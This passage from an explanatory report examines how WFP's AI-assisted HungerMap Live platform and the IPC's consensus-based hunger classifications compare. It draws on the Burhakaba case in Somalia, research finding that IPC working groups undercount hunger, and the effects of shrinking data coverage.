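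WFP released a new version of the platform in April 2026, covering more than 50 countries. It combines information from more than 300 WFP analysts with government statistics, data on climate, markets and farming, and classifications by the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership whose analysts assess hunger together. The platform shows how severe hunger is now, which regions need urgent attention and what is contributing to hunger there. It also forecasts food needs for 16 countries that WFP calls hunger hotspots, using models developed with Google's support. WFP's announcement gives no figures for the accuracy of these forecasts.

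### The warning in Burhakaba

WFP can reach only about one in ten people in need in Somalia, so its staff have to leave out many places where people are hungry. UN News (2026) describes how staff used the platform's AI tools and data collected by partners to identify urgent need in Burhakaba, a district about 180 kilometres northwest of Mogadishu. WFP then gave food assistance to 48,000 people and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. Simon Renk, WFP's head of analysis in Somalia, said "we knew it prior", meaning before children's malnutrition led to displacement or death. UN News adds that the platform's data cannot replace assessments on the ground.

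This is the agency's own account, and it has no comparison group. Measuring the platform's contribution would require knowing where WFP would have sent the food without it.

WFP had other reasons to look at Burhakaba. Somalia's Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit (FSNAU, 2026) reports that 37.1% of young children in the district's farming and herding communities were acutely malnourished in April. *Somalia Alert May 14, 2026* (2026), from the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), warned that areas in and around the Bay region, where Burhakaba lies, risked famine from June. IPC analysts also identified a famine risk in the district in May. UN News gives no date for the platform's warning, so the warning may have given WFP extra time or only confirmed what surveyors had already found.

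Acute malnutrition had fallen to 22.6% by August, which is still critical but below the 30% threshold that is one of the three criteria for famine. WFP's food reached the equivalent of about a quarter of the district's estimated 200,000 people (population figure from ARY News' *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022*). The aid may well have helped, but changes in disease, rain or prices could also have contributed.

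The fall in malnutrition does not show that the warning was mistaken either. FSNAU's *2026 Jilaal Impact IPC Analyses Key Findings and Recommendations* (2026) warned of a risk of famine if the April–June rains failed, food prices kept rising sharply, and aid did not expand to the most vulnerable. An agency that responds to such a warning by expanding aid changes one of its conditions. Hope Michelson, an economist who studies hunger assessments, says that "if they're correct and effective, they're always wrong". This makes both forecasts and expert warnings hard to score for accuracy.

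### How IPC analysts agree on a phase

The IPC grew out of aid work in Somalia in 2004. Nicholas Haan, an American working on the UN's aid effort, wanted a system in which international experts and Somali leaders would agree on how severe hunger was. According to CNBC Africa, he believes hard decisions about where to send aid were easier to accept because local people had helped gather the evidence. The IPC now has 21 partner organisations and works in about 30 countries, and agencies use its results to allocate more than $6 billion in aid a year.

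Swissinfo's *Five charts to explain the world's food crises* (2026) defines the five phases of the IPC. Phase 1 is minimal food insecurity. In Phase 2, households eat just enough but struggle to pay for other essentials. Phase 3, or crisis, includes households that eat too little and households that barely meet their food needs by giving up essential assets. Phase 4 is an emergency, and Phase 5 is catastrophe or famine.

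1. A technical working group in the country gathers evidence, including household food surveys, malnutrition rates, food prices and rainfall.
2. The analysts compare the survey results with thresholds in the IPC's manual. Each indicator implies a share of the population in each phase.
3. They work through a shared worksheet and discuss how reliable the evidence is, why indicators disagree, and what they know about the place.
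4. They agree on the share of people in each phase. If at least 20% are in Phase 3 or worse, the area as a whole is in crisis.
5. They usually repeat the exercise for the coming months, using explicit assumptions about rain, prices and aid.

The third step is the context analysis that agencies often propose as a check on models. Analysts need it because the indicators often conflict. Food Security Portal's *Right‑Sizing Food Assistance* describes tests across thousands of areas that generally found very low correlations between common hunger indicators, even those that measured similar things. For example, a household may eat many kinds of food but too little of each.

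Because of the threshold in the fourth step, a small difference in judgement can change a whole district's classification. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 people, five indicators put 12%, 18%, 22%, 26% and 32% of the population in Phase 3 or worse. The average, 22%, would make the district a crisis area. If the analysts trust the lower figures more and settle on 19%, they count only 3,000 fewer hungry people, but the district drops to Phase 2 and may lose its claim to urgent aid.

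### Do the analysts count too few?

Erin Lentz, Kathy Baylis, Hope Michelson and Chungmann Kim examined nearly 10,000 IPC assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023, covering 917 million people. They published their results in *Nature Food* in 2025, and UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* summarises them. The team first interviewed people at about 20 humanitarian organisations that use the IPC. Interviewees tended to assume that the IPC exaggerated hunger, but the data suggested that it underestimated hunger.

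Using the information available to the working groups, the researchers estimated that 293.1 million people were in Phase 3 or worse. The groups had counted 226.9 million. The difference of 66.2 million is more than a fifth of the researchers' estimate.

The agreed figures also clustered just below 20%, the threshold for a crisis classification, in several countries with different levels of hunger. If analysts judged each area only on its merits, the number of areas at each figure should change smoothly across the threshold, because food conditions don't change abruptly there. The undercount was also worse where the evidence was noisier or more contradictory.

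The 66.2 million figure is less certain than the clustering, because nobody measured each person's hunger directly. *Analyzing the Internal Consistency of IPC AFI and AMN Analyses*, an earlier IPC-commissioned report whose main findings the article presents, defines the effect of consensus as the gap between the average of the food security indicators and the agreed result. Analysts who agree on a result below that average may be making a mistake, or they may know that a harvest or aid delivery has improved conditions since the survey. Researchers had the same difficulty telling an error from a correction when villagers in Indonesia overruled the formula.

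Good local knowledge could explain some of the lower figures, but not why so many of them fall just below 20%. It is also not obvious why such knowledge would lower the count more when the indicators conflict. Analysts are probably choosing the lower classification in some cases where they are unsure.

Their reasons are less clear. Baylis thinks the groups undercount when in doubt because they worry about being accused of exaggeration. Pressure from governments or donors could produce the same clustering, and the figures alone are not enough to distinguish it from honest caution. An IPC group needs broad agreement for others to accept its conclusions, so anyone with an interest in a lower figure has some influence over the result.

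### The IPC's case for consensus

In 2022, the IPC commissioned the first external study of its accuracy. In its own summary of the study, reproduced by Baylis's research group, EDGE Lab (2024), the IPC acknowledges that working groups identified fewer people in crisis than the researchers' reference points implied. It defends the process on the grounds that the indicators often disagree, which makes some judgement necessary, and that the groups' classifications were highly consistent with its technical manual.

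According to the commissioned report, the IPC regards consensus as a way to include different interpretations, account for context, overcome data gaps and win acceptance for the result. These are good reasons for discussion, but none requires the group to choose the lower figure when evidence conflicts. Acceptance is also a poor guide to accuracy, as the Indonesian villages showed.

The researchers found little evidence that groups ignored any particular indicator, but the groups treated the indicators differently from one analysis to another, which makes their results harder to compare. A related working paper, *Inside the black box*, found some evidence that groups weighed indicators differently over time even for the same location. Such a change could be sensible if a survey had become less reliable, but without a written reason an outsider cannot tell whether it was considered or arbitrary.

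Lentz and colleagues write that machine learning could improve data collection and modelling but should not replace the current process, and the IPC does not propose letting a computer make the decision either. The commissioned study recommends looking into automated analyses, paired with documentation, to support the discussion. A group could see the average of the indicators and, if it chose another figure, explain why in writing. Analysts might follow the automated figure too readily, as some caseworkers did in Allegheny County, so each should write down their own estimate before seeing it.

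### Formulas, forecasts and analysts compared

WFP's Consolidated Approach for Reporting Indicators of Food Security (CARI) combines households' survey answers by fixed rules, which leaves much less room for discussion than the IPC's use of judgement. Rose and Collins (2025) compared the two systems' results for 1,044 areas in 11 countries in a WFP-sponsored report, *Examining the Alignment of the CARI and IPC Food Security Assessment Systems*.

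WFP's summary reports that CARI correctly identified 80% of countries where hunger was widespread according to the IPC, and correctly ruled out 86% of less affected countries. Agreement on individual areas was only moderate. The two methods could therefore give similar answers about which countries need help but different answers about many districts within them.

CARI generally found more hunger than the IPC, which WFP attributes to the IPC's "conservative consensus process". This fits the findings of Lentz and colleagues but does not confirm them fully independently, because both studies compare the analysts' decisions with survey indicators. If those indicators overstate hunger, the analysts will look too cautious in both. WFP also depends on donors who respond to estimates of need, so its view of which method is right deserves some scrutiny.

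*An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security projections* (2024) compared projections by FEWS NET's analysts with later assessments and found the projections 78% accurate overall, with large differences between regions and periods. This is encouraging, but as with the damage maps, high overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most to an agency, in this case failures to predict which districts will newly fall into crisis.

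The IPC-commissioned study compared the IPC's projections with its later assessments and found no systematic over- or underprediction. But working groups produce both the projections and the assessments. If a group projects that 18% of a district's people will be in Phase 3 or worse and later assesses the share at 18%, the projection looks perfect, even if the true share was 23% both times.

Agreement between HungerMap Live and the IPC does not establish that either is correct, because the platform uses IPC data. If its forecasting models are trained on past IPC classifications, they may repeat any underestimates of hunger in them. A fair comparison would record separate forecasts from the model and the analysts for the same districts, then measure food consumption and malnutrition there with a new survey. It would also need to include districts that neither had identified as urgent, to find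 hunger that both had missed.

### What analysts added in Somalia

In Somalia in 2026, analysts corrected a forecast after conditions changed. allAfrica's *Somalie* (2026), a UN account of the May analysis, reports that about six million people faced Phase 3 or worse between April and June, over half a million more than originally projected. The analysts cited poor rains and displacement by conflict, as well as a sharp rise in food prices linked to the war in the Middle East. They were correcting their own earlier projection, not a computer's, and they published the correction about halfway through the period it covered.

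A single automatic indicator can also miss hunger caused by price rises. In June the *Somalia Joint Monitoring Report* (2026) recorded 26 critical drought alerts based on vegetation, concentrated in Bay and five other regions. But it attributed the projected increase in people in Phase 4 mainly to food prices, particularly in urban centres. An agency that followed only the vegetation alerts would probably have overlooked poor families in towns, who can go hungry when food is too expensive, even if nearby pasture is green. HungerMap Live does include market prices, so this example supports using several kinds of data as much as it supports using analysts.

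Analysts can also withdraw a warning. In September they found that displaced people in the Baidoa area risked famine in a plausible worst case. In November, IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) reported that the risk had receded. According to Williams (2026), in *Baidoa famine risk eases but 5.3 million Somalis still face severe food shortages*, there had been none of the extreme flooding and displacement that analysts had feared from El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that often brings heavy rain to East Africa. The displaced people remained in Phase 4, so the lower famine risk was not a reason for agencies to leave.

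These revisions show that analysts took account of new information, but nobody has reported whether the new figures in these cases were more accurate than those a model would have produced from the same information.

### When the data disappear

Conflict and aid cuts can remove the evidence that both models and analysts depend on. In Burhakaba, the number of sites offering health and nutrition services fell from 16 in 2023–24 to an average of three in 2026. Fewer children used the services as a result, so a model that relied on treatment records could have shown an improvement. Surveyors who examined children in the community found the opposite, and that more than 36% had been ill in the previous two weeks. This local evidence could correct the misleading record only because someone had the money and access to do a survey.

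Missing data have already distorted global totals. ReliefWeb's *Acute Food Insecurity in 2025* estimates that 318 million people are acutely food insecure, down from 343 million in 2024, but attributes the decrease mainly to reduced country coverage and data availability. Farming Portal's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026) says that 18 of the 65 countries and territories selected for analysis in another global report had no usable data on acute hunger, partly because of too little funding and restrictions on collecting or sharing data. WFP says that its data coverage shrank by 25% in the year before the new HungerMap Live appeared.

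A model can estimate hunger in an unsurveyed district from similar places. But if a road closure or siege has made the district unlike those places, the estimate may be badly wrong, and without a survey nobody will know. Local analysts may hear about the closure from traders or health workers, but they may still choose too low a figure because working groups tend to count fewer hungry people when the evidence is noisy. Cutting surveys could therefore make hunger look smaller, both by removing places from the total and by making analysts more cautious about the places that remain.

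An agency that can fund only a few new surveys could start with districts just below the 20% threshold where the indicators disagree. A survey there could change the district's classification, whereas a district at 45% would probably still be classified as in crisis after another survey. The agency should also survey some districts with no recent data, including ones that the model rates as safe. Where fighting keeps surveyors out, it could telephone residents and traders, though the hungriest people may have no working phone.
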